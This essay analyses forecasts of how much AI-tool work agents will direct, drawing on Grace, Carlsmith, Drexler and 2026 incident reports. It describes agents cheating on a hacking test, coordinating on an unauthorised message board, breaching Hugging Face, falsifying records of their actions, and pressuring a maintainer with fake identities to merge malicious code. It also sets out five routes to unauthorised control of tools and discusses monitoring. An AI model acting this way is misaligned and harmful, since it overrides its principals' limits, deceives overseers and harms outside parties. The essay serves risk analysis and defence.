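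Grace lists three advantages an agent could still have. First, there may be no equivalent tool, for example if training a system to be that capable always turns it into an agent. Second, an agent can use the final goal to guide every choice, while a tool has information about only its own part of the job. Third, an agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate program. Similarly, someone who is quick at mental arithmetic uses it constantly in the supermarket, where getting out a calculator would be too much trouble.

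She thinks this last advantage matters most in work that is brief, fast and unimportant. A person making one large financial decision will take a minute to find a calculator, so being good at mental arithmetic helps little. By the same reasoning, agents might take over rapid exchanges and fast-changing contests, while people with tools keep doing large, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

Large tasks, however, are mostly made of small ones. People choose which disease to study once, but the research that follows requires thousands of searches, calculations and corrections, and the smoother connection helps with each of them. OpenAI's researchers are arguably doing the kind of work that Grace expected people and tools to keep, and by mid-August 2026 they were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Yet people still choose which ideas to pursue. Her prediction looks wrong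 about who does advanced science hour by hour, at least at the AI companies, but so far right about who makes the big decisions.

If that division lasts, agents could direct most of the work done by non-agentic AI, as the argument concludes, but only in the sense that they make most of the requests. People like the engineer who read every line of her agent's code could still decide what most of the work is for.

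### When people stop checking

People who keep the large decisions must also check the work that comes back, and competition may lead them to check less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set engineers a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

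The average active developer at one company went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers attribute a smaller rise to AI, 46% in their main estimate, because output was also growing across the company for other reasons. The typical pull request got bigger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But the company had bought its developers as much AI as they wanted and was pushing them to use it, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

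Reviewers could not keep up. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

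The share of pull requests that received a human review with a written comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

This suggests that people are delegating direction as well as execution, because deciding whether to accept a piece of work is part of directing it. But the developer who submitted a change may have read it carefully first, and people at the company presumably decided which changes could skip human review. Also, an AI reviewer that only returns comments is a tool rather than an agent. The figures show most clearly that the company gave up many of its human checks within a year, with AI doing much of the checking that people used to do.

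The company may have had good reason. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the merge rate did not fall by much. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a gradual decline is still possible.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a theoretical model to argue that this pattern will spread. In their model, getting a machine to do a task becomes cheaper as computing improves, but checking the result depends on limited human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and firms start to profit from using unchecked work.

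A sensible owner could let an agent's orders go unchecked. Suppose it costs the supermarket $20 of the manager's time to check an agent's fruit order, and that she catches every bad one. One order in 100 is bad and would cost the shop $1,000. Checking then prevents an average loss of $10 per order, so the shop saves money by not checking. But suppose each bad order also costs the growers $2,000. The combined loss to the shop and the growers then averages $30 per order, which would make checking worth the $20. The shop has no financial reason to count the growers' losses unless a contract or a law makes it pay for them.

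Catalini and colleagues add that the number of people who can check AI's work may shrink. Beginners learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which firms automate first. Experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. The researchers also warn against having AI check AI, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors and create false confidence.

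All of this comes from a model, not data. The model's weakest assumption is probably that checking will continue to take a lot of effort. A person can check a great deal of work with little effort when a program must pass automatic tests or a proof must satisfy a proof-checking program. She still has to confirm that the tests cover what she cares about, but she can do that once for thousands of results. The model fits better where nobody can write such a test, as with a hiring decision or a plan for a new shop.

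### Whether distrust will hold people back

Grace expected distrust to give people with tools an advantage over agents. An agent whose aims differ slightly from its owner's does a slightly worse job. Even if its aims match exactly, an owner who can't confirm this has to allow for a mismatch, which makes the agent less attractive to use. Grace described this as one more force against agents, and expected people to keep giving jobs to humans with tools where trust mattered, unless agents were hugely better.

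OpenAI had more reason than most to distrust its agents in 2026, and it slowed its own work in response. In July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. According to its September account, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

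But nothing in the account suggests that researchers went back to directing their tools by hand. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, a month after the attack, they were running for about three times as many hours as people worked, which is the source of the 3.1 agent-workdays figure. The company added controls and monitoring for its agents and kept using them.

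Distrust of one model also moved work to others. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total fell little. These figures cover the training of models and experiments on them, so they don't directly show who was directing the work.

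This is one company's account of itself, and few other firms have as much to gain from agents or as much skill in containing them. A bank or hospital that could lose its licence over a single failure has a stronger reason to keep a person in charge, so Grace's objection may be more accurate for such institutions.

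## How agents might gain control of tools without permission

So far, somebody has always chosen to let an agent direct a tool, but an agent could also start directing tools that nobody had put in its charge. Suppose the supermarket's manager asks an agent to order next week's fruit, and the agent queries the forecasting program. She has delegated that query even if she never mentioned the program, because it is an obvious part of the job. But suppose the agent's login also opens head office's pricing program, and the agent uses it to cut the price of strawberries. She never agreed to that, and she probably had no authority to. Delegation is a knowing transfer, so its limits depend on what the principal accepted or plainly would have accepted, whatever the login allows.

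This agent may have no aims of its own. Cheaper strawberries sell faster, so the price cut reduces waste, which may be what the manager asked for. In the best-documented real cases, from July 2026, agents also exceeded their authority while trying to complete tasks people had given them.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and meant each one to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.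 Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials (passwords and digital keys) and a limited amount of internal data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers.

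OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack largely to agents trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents also adopted goals from one another, and OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. The cheating gained the agents nothing, because they already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

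Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. These occurred in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

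AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so, as Scientific American points out, they did not break out of its sandboxes. AISI also had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. But AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

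These incidents are strong evidence that agents can knowingly exceed their authority in pursuit of an assigned task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they described it in their own reasoning as unethical and out of scope. Some refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical."

The incidents are weaker evidence about how often agents will do this in ordinary use. Both organisations had switched off safeguards to test what the models could do, and OpenAI later found that its production set-up could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. The outside check on OpenAI's account was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to review only events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the training in which agents first learned to contact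 each other.

Neither incident shows that agents can keep control of tool AI. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert. Having access to a company's servers for a few days is also very different from choosing its forecasting program's tasks for months.

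### Five routes

To direct tools for long, an agent would need access that lasts beyond a single run and that nobody revokes. It could try to get this access in at least five ways.

An agent might use access that somebody gave it for one job to do another. It can do this if its credentials allow more than the job requires, as the fruit-ordering agent's login did. Narrow permissions usually prevent this, and people who read the logs can detect it and act. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for a store of software packages so they could install what they needed. Agents used the same credentials to leave each other messages there, and OpenAI notes that they did not need a security flaw to build this first message board.

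People had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Buying or renting AI services takes money, or an account that somebody else pays for. An agent generally can't sign a contract in its own name, so the bill goes to a person or company that may ask what it was for. Grace suggests that AI systems that lack people's legal rights may be at a disadvantage in trade. The bill is less of an obstacle where spending on AI is already large and nobody matches it to particular tasks. If a company with 800 developers spent $856 a month on each, the average that He and colleagues found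 for one coding product, it would spend about $685,000 a month. One per cent of that, nearly $7,000, would pay for many queries.

An agent can also use strangers' accounts, as the OpenAI agents did when they found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. That access is easily lost, because the owner or the service can cancel a credential as soon as somebody notices.

An agent that builds its own tools needs computing power, data and somewhere to store the result. Small tools are easy to build. The agents at OpenAI, for example, wrote and maintained software that the whole group shared. Training a large predictor unnoticed is far harder, because it uses a lot of computing power, which the owners of computers usually meter. An agent could instead download a publicly released model, but it would still need hardware to run it.

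Agents can raise their share by building new tools, without taking anything from anyone. In the hypothetical economy where agents began with 20 of 100 units of thinking, building tools that did another 5 units would give them 25 of 105, or about 24%.

An agent might also persuade the people who run a tool to use it on the agent's behalf. This is delegation if the agent asks honestly, but not if it deceives them, because they haven't knowingly transferred anything. The agent needs a way to reach them and a believable identity, and it has to overcome their suspicion and any rule that requires a second opinion. Suspicion was enough to prevent this in AISI's case. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with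 no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

An agent may find other agents easier to persuade than people. One OpenAI agent noted that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had received permission. One coordinating agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

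An agent at AISI also planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. This was perhaps the closest either incident came to an agent taking control of other people's AI. A firm that replaces the person who runs a tool with an agent may therefore lose the suspicion that protected the software project.

Finally, an agent can gain influence by shaping the requests or reports people rely on, even if people still make the decisions. To do this, it must sit between people and their tools, a position owners often give it for ordinary business reasons. The supermarket's agent might pass on only the forecasts that favour large orders. The manager would still choose how much fruit to buy, but the agent's selection would largely determine her choice. She is better protected if she can look at the original forecasts, has a second source, and knows the business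 well enough to notice when a summary looks odd.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

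Reports can mislead even when no agent is involved. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers can optimise a system to give good advice without optimising it to make people accept the advice. He concedes that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

Misusing existing access and shaping reports are probably the easiest methods for an agent, because working agents already have logins and write summaries. Both can also look a lot like normal work.

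### The planning overhang

An agent that tried any of these routes would need good judgement about what to attempt, and it might borrow that judgement from tools. AI researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for computing power that builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it, so that the software becomes powerful as soon as it arrives. A planning overhang would be a similar stock of non-agentic planning and forecasting ability that a later agent could use at once. The argument that this is dangerous goes:

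1. Non-agentic AI becomes very good at planning and forecasting.
2. Agents can query it.
3. An agent that follows its advice acts much more competently than it could alone.
4. So even a weak agent could be dangerous as soon as it pursued bad ends.

If the argument is right, there will be no period, as people might have hoped, in which misaligned agents exist but are too clumsy to do much damage. The argument also implies that better planners can help agents more than people. A planner that improves from slightly below human level to human level helps a weak agent a great deal but helps people little, because they could already plan that well.

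One possible response is to develop agents sooner and planners more slowly, so that the overhang stays small. This would bring forward the dangerous part, the agents, on the assumption that somebody will build them anyway. That assumption isn't always safe, since societies have held back from some technologies, such as human cloning.

This proposal is now partly out of date. Developers build agents out of the same general models that answer questions about plans, so the best agent and the best general planner are often the same model, which leaves little overhang between them. An overhang remains where a specialised tool is much better than any agent at its task, or where an agent running on a weak model can query a stronger one.

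Such an agent may not be able to query every tool. Commercial services require an account and payment, and their providers can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. No provider controls access to published models in this way, and OpenAI expects open-source models to soon match the capabilities of the agents in its incident. The second premise is therefore best supported for planners somewhat less capable than the best ones.

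The third premise requires the agent to have access and also to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and carry out the plan. The antibody-designing agents showed that access alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose a weak agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, and failing any step ruins the plan. Its chance of completing a 20-step plan is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, even if the plan has no mistakes. A better planner might find a five-step plan, which would raise the chance to about 59%. Good advice can therefore help a weak agent a lot, but it doesn't make the agent as capable as the planner.

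Advice also helps someone less if they lack the means to act on it. Grace points out that money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason to think intelligence always outweighs them. She cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This comparison is only suggestive, because an excellent planner might give an agent a far larger advantage than 30 points of IQ. Grace adds that chaos in some systems, such as the weather, limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

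An agent might ask for advice on how to get resources. The agents in the Hugging Face attack started with a sandbox and a package store, and within days they had credentials for another company's servers. But they also had computing power that OpenAI was paying for, and the agents that drove the attack used an exceptional amount of it. The attack faded as their runs ended.

### Defenders with the same tools

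If a weak agent can consult an excellent planner, so can the people who want to stop it. Drexler expects the most worrying agents, which can thoroughly modify themselves, to emerge in a world that already has superhuman AI services. People could use those services to prepare, for example by finding security flaws and planning responses to attacks. An unaligned agent would then face defenders with services at least as strong as its own, who could withstand it without having to make it share their values.

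OpenAI's experience gives this some support. When the company ran its current monitors on the records of the incident, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the monitors had not been running on that test, and strong defensive services protect defenders only if they use them.

Defenders may also have weaker tools than attackers. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, imagines that the United States makes a secret advance in AI hardware. Other countries could then be unable to run its software even if they obtained it, which would remove the balance that Drexler's argument depends on. The post is about rivalry between states, but an agent that gained control of the leading country's services would have the same advantage.

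A deeper problem with Drexler's reply is that it assumes the defenders still direct their own services. In the invented economy described earlier, people and agents each do 10 units of thinking and tools do 80. If a tenth of the agents are misaligned and people direct all the tools, the misaligned agents control 1 unit and everyone else controls 99. If agents direct the tools, the misaligned tenth controls 9 units and the defenders control 91. But if all the agents run on one model and share its flaw, they control 90 units and people control 10. The defensive services may be as strong as before, but misaligned agents would direct them.

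The Hugging Face attack shows why shared flaws matter. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, and nearly all the agents involved were copies of the same model. These agents had often looked for ways to cheat before they found the board, so other copies might have behaved better. But a defence using models from several developers would be less likely to fail all at once.

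One reason to expect people to stay in charge, according to Drexler, is that competition gives them little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A security team can take a week to decide which systems deserve the most protection, but it may have only seconds to stop an attack. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for the most severe cases. People can keep effective control of such a system by deciding in advance what should trigger it, but if they leave that decision to an agent, the defence is only as trustworthy as the agent.

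## Forecasts of the share

Agents could come to control tools because people hand the tools over, or because agents take them without permission. In *Will AI end everything?*, a 2023 talk, Grace guessed that agents would control about 20% of the thinking done by non-agentic AI, by whatever route. This is close to a forecast of $c$, the fraction of tools' work that agents direct. It is the least supported number in the talk, since she gave no argument for it and invited her audience to find a better estimate.

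The guess was one step in Grace's estimate of how much of the thinking added by AI would push towards futures that people would hate. In the talk, Grace treats thinking as a resource, like petrol. Eight billion people do about eight billion years of it each year, including small tasks such as working out where to put a foot, and much of it helps someone towards a goal. AI will add a great deal more.

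### A chain of guesses

She expected AI's thinking to dwarf humanity's eventually, so she left human thinking out of the total. Four guesses then determine the answer.

| Quantity | Grace's guess |
|---|---|
| AI systems that are agents | 28% |
| Agents' own thinking that they can use for their own goals | 50% |
| Tools' thinking that agents control | 20% |
| Agents' goals that would make the long-run future bad | 50% |

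Grace's 28% reflects her belief that buyers want agents, but not very zealous ones. For example, someone who hires a wedding planner wants help with the flowers and music, but doesn't want the planner to settle a family feud to improve the seating. Grace also considered that training might produce agents by accident, that systems which copy people might copy their agency, and that consistent systems waste less effort working against themselves. She found most of these considerations ambiguous.

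One reader replied that clients restrict a wedding planner only because they expect meddling to go badly, and that a client who knew the planner was also good with families and finances would ask for more. That reply has grown stronger since 2023, because agents have become competent at much longer tasks.

The 28% may also be too low because it is a fraction of systems, which the talk uses as a stand-in for a fraction of thinking. An agent can do far more thinking than a tool that answers one question. Among OpenAI's business users, for example, only a minority used the Codex agent, but it produced most of the tokens.

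Grace chose 50% for the second quantity because an agent has to spend some of its effort on its users' tasks. People would stop running an agent that did nothing useful if they had other systems to choose from. With less competition, agents could devote more of their thinking to their own goals.

The last 50% covers the argument that agents whose goals differ from people's would compete with people for resources. But AI has learned to draw human faces very accurately, and Grace thought it might learn human values just as well. Many goals are also too modest to justify a bid for power, such as Grace's own goal of getting a green card.

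However, a limited set of training examples is consistent with many possible goals. A system might behave well in training only so that people keep running it, then pursue a different goal later. Grace thought this argument was important but felt she didn't understand it very well, and she settled on an estimate of one half.

Together, the guesses give

$$0.5 \times (0.28 \times 0.5 + 0.72 \times 0.2) = 0.142$$

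Out of every 100 units of AI thinking, agents use 14 units of their own thinking for their own goals and control another 14.4 units of tools' thinking. Half of these 28.4 units serve bad goals, which gives the 14% on Grace's slides. Tools account for slightly more than half of that 14%, and their portion comes entirely from the guess with no argument behind it.

### Which guess matters most

The next table shows what happens to the 14% if one guess changes to 0% or 100% while the others stay the same.

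| Guess changed | Result at 0% | Result at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are agents | 10% | 25% |
| Agents' thinking used for their own goals | 7% | 21% |
| Tools' thinking that agents control | 7% | 43% |
| Agents' goals that are bad | 0% | 28% |

Control of tools has the largest effect, with a range of 36 percentage points. The number of agents matters little. In this model, turning a tool into an agent raises the share of its thinking under AI control only from 20% to 50%, because the new agent still has to work for its users.

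The ranking is different for small changes. Halving the fraction of bad goals halves the result, to 7%, while halving the figure for tools reduces it only to about 11%. Control of tools ranks first for larger changes because its figure can rise so far from 20%.

The 14% is also an average over many possible futures, so it fits very different risks. Agents with bad goals might have 14% of AI's thinking in every future, which people could perhaps survive, or all of it in one future out of seven and none in the rest. Grace later modelled this spread, and in 27% of the model's futures more thinking went towards bad outcomes than good ones. The model needed a further guess about how much thinking goes towards good futures, since people spend theirs on all sorts of things.

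She then lowered the 27% to a probability of about 18% that bad agents would take control of the future. Her reasons were that agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way, and that people might keep power by owning things even if they did little of the thinking. Adding other ways AI could ruin the future brought her total to 19%. She described the inputs as made up and said she might change her mind about the total the next day.

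### What the guesses imply about direction

Grace's agents control about 28% of AI's thinking, but the agent-directed share is larger. It counts everything that agents think, including the work they do for their users. If human thinking is left out, as in the talk, then agents do 28 units, tools do 72, and taking the 20% as $c$ gives

$$s = \frac{28 + 0.2 \times 72}{100} \approx 42\%$$

The 20% could also cover only the tools' thinking that agents use for their own goals, with agents directing more of it on their users' behalf. If agents split their use of tools as they split their own thinking, half for users and half for themselves, they would direct 40% of tools' work, and $s$ would be about 57%. The talk doesn't make clear which reading is right, so the same guesses can put $s$ above or below half.

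Human thinking lowers both figures. If people did as much thinking as all AI systems combined, the shares would be 21% and 28%.

### A slow arrival and a flood

Grace's 2022 essay described a much slower change, in which advanced AI at first supplies a "minuscule fraction" of the world's cognitive labour and takes several decades to supply most of it. By then, people have long experience of dealing with agents that try to gain power.

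She wrote this to illustrate how things might look if one of her objections to the case for AI risk turned out to matter, so it is not quite a forecast. She claimed more firmly that AI would presumably do most of the thinking eventually if people kept building hardware.

How long that takes depends on the rate of growth. Suppose AI starts out doing a thousandth as much thinking as people do, and human thinking stays constant. AI then needs about 10 doublings to catch up, which takes 30 years if its thinking doubles every three years and 10 years if it doubles annually. Given how fast the use of agents grew at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, several decades now looks too long for AI companies and may be too long for everyone else.

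By April 2026, Grace had come to expect that the new cognitive labour would go mostly to the new agents. She gave no date or percentage, but "mostly" presumably means more than half. Her 2023 guesses had agents controlling only about 28% of AI's thinking.

In the 2023 model, raising the share of AI's thinking that agents control from 28% to 50% would require them to control half of tools' thinking instead of a fifth. With the other guesses unchanged, having more agents would raise the share to 50% only if every AI system were an agent. Her later expectation therefore requires agents either to take over much more of the tools' work or to keep control of more of their own thinking.

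The two views could only just be consistent, because 28% is an average. If agents controlled slightly more than half of the thinking in slightly more than half of possible futures, and none in the rest, the average would be just over 25%. For the average to be only 28%, agents would therefore have to control very little of the thinking in the remaining futures. It seems more likely that Grace changed her mind, or that she meant something looser by "in the hands of" than "control" meant in the talk.

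In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) began her outline of the argument for extinction with the claim that people will make AI that does everything better than humans. If this happens, employers will have little reason to pay for human thinking, and people's share of the total will shrink. That would raise the agents' share even if the agents never directed any tools.

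### Incentives to build agents

Most other forecasts concern the conditions under which agents might direct tools. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps. The first two concern whether people could build a certain kind of agent and whether they would have strong reasons to.

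These agents, which he calls APS systems, must have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand what they could gain by having power over people. An agent that orders fruit for a supermarket would make and carry out plans, but it would lack the other two properties.

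Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. If they were, he gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, which makes the chance of both 52%. "Incentives" has a broad meaning here. If people want tables, and the cheapest ones to make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants them to be flammable. Similarly, there could be strong incentives to build agents if they were the cheapest way to get work done, even if buyers would rather have tools.

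The remaining 20% comes mainly from the chance that collections of specialised systems could do the work without together forming an APS system. Carlsmith expected non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy either way, so his 80% is compatible with widespread use of tools and doesn't settle who would direct them. Agents could also direct most tools in the 20% of cases where the incentives to build APS systems are weak, because calling a forecasting program doesn't take superhuman strategy.

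In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate of catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%. He didn't say in it which of the six steps he had changed his mind about, so it doesn't show that his forecast for agents rose. His estimate of 65% by 2070 for the first step looks low after agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although one successful attack doesn't prove that they can outperform the best human hackers.

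A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, went through the same six steps in 2023. They were more confident than he was that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 (80%) and that people would have strong incentives to build them (90%). But they put the overall chance of catastrophe at only 1%. They thought it much less likely that misaligned agents would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (25%, against his 65%), or that damage on that scale would go on to disempower nearly everyone (5%, against his 40%).

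Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. Superforecasters in the same project gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems. An APS system has to be exceptional at only some important tasks, whereas AGI usually means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work.

### When agents become able, and what people do then

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Half of the probability therefore falls between 2027 and 2045, an 18-year span long enough for either a sudden change or something closer to the slow arrival in Grace's 2022 essay.

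The reasoning behind those dates is more relevant to tools than the dates themselves. Astral Codex Ten considers AI already smart enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, and lists its remaining faults as confusion, weak agency, poor awareness of its situation and a tendency to make things up. If this is right, AI can answer hard questions before it can be trusted to decide which questions to ask. For a period, which in software may already be ending, AI would do a great deal of thinking while people still directed most of it.

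*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, forecasts that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI as AI takes over other tasks. It doesn't forecast what share of requests to tools will come from agents, and its prediction could come true with $c$ close to 0 or close to 1. A person who spends the day setting limits for a hundred agents is controlling AI, even if the agents direct every tool.

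| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 2022 | AI's fraction of all thinking | Tiny at first, most after several decades | Illustrates an objection |
| Grace | 2023 | Tools' thinking that agents control | 20% | Average over scenarios, no date |
| Grace | 2023 | AI thinking that serves agents' bad goals | 14% | Leaves out human thinking, no date |
| Grace | April 2026 | New thinking that falls to agents | "Mostly" | On the current path, no date |
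| Carlsmith | 2021 | APS systems are feasible | 65% | By 2070 |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Strong incentives to build them | 80% | By 2070, if feasible |
| Superforecasters | 2023 | Strong incentives to build them | 90% | By 2070, if feasible |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 or later | AGI exists | 25%, 50%, 75% | By 2027, 2034, 2045 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Human work spent controlling AI | Rising | No percentage |

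Only the 20% figure is about who controls tools, and it has no date, so nobody can say when to judge whether it was right. The forecasts with dates are about whether agents will exist.

### Low, middle and high views

Turning these outlooks into shares with the accounting formula requires numbers that the forecasters didn't supply. The low and high views below use only assumed inputs. In the low view, people still do half of all thinking and direct most tools. In the high view, agents do most of the thinking themselves and direct most of the remaining tools. The middle view uses Grace's 2023 guesses, with the 20% as $c$.

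| View | People, $H$ | Agents, $A$ | Tools, $T$ | $c$ | Agent-directed share | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 | 45 | 20% | 14% | Assumed |
| Middle | 0 | 28 | 72 | 20% | 42% | Grace's guesses |
| High | 5 | 60 | 35 | 80% | 88% | Assumed |

In the middle view, agents would direct more than half of all thinking once $c$ passed about 31%. So a forecaster would predict that agents will direct most thinking if they accepted everything else in the talk but thought agents would direct a third of tools' work instead of a fifth. A disagreement that small could easily come from different ideas about what counts as directing a tool.

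The gap between the low and high views has three numerical sources, and changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change | Low view, from 14% | High view, from 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the other view's human thinking | 27% | 46% |
| Use the other view's balance of agents and tools | 35% | 78% |
| Use the other view's $c$ | 41% | 67% |

The first change depends mostly on when AI becomes capable. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 will give very different answers about 2035, even if they agree about what happens after AGI. They should disagree much less about 2070.

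The second is about whether tools will remain in use. Carlsmith took seriously the chance that specialised systems would do most of the important work, and under Grace's 28% figure, tools would also do most of AI's thinking. Others expect general agents to take over this work, which would also raise the agent-directed share.

In the low view, where tools do nine times as much thinking as agents, the speed of delegation matters most. If people handed those tools to agents as quickly as the high view assumes, the share would nearly triple. In the high view, there is less tool work to hand over, so the speed of delegation matters less than the amount of thinking people still do.

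The table leaves out the last source of disagreement, the meaning of control, because it changes none of the inputs. If the high view is right, agents will direct 88 of every 100 units of thinking. If they do what their owners want, people will effectively control almost everything, and most human work might consist of supervising agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Grace guessed that agents would use half of their own thinking for their own goals. If they did the same with the thinking they direct, they would divert 44 of the 88 units. Logs of tool use could look much the same in both cases.
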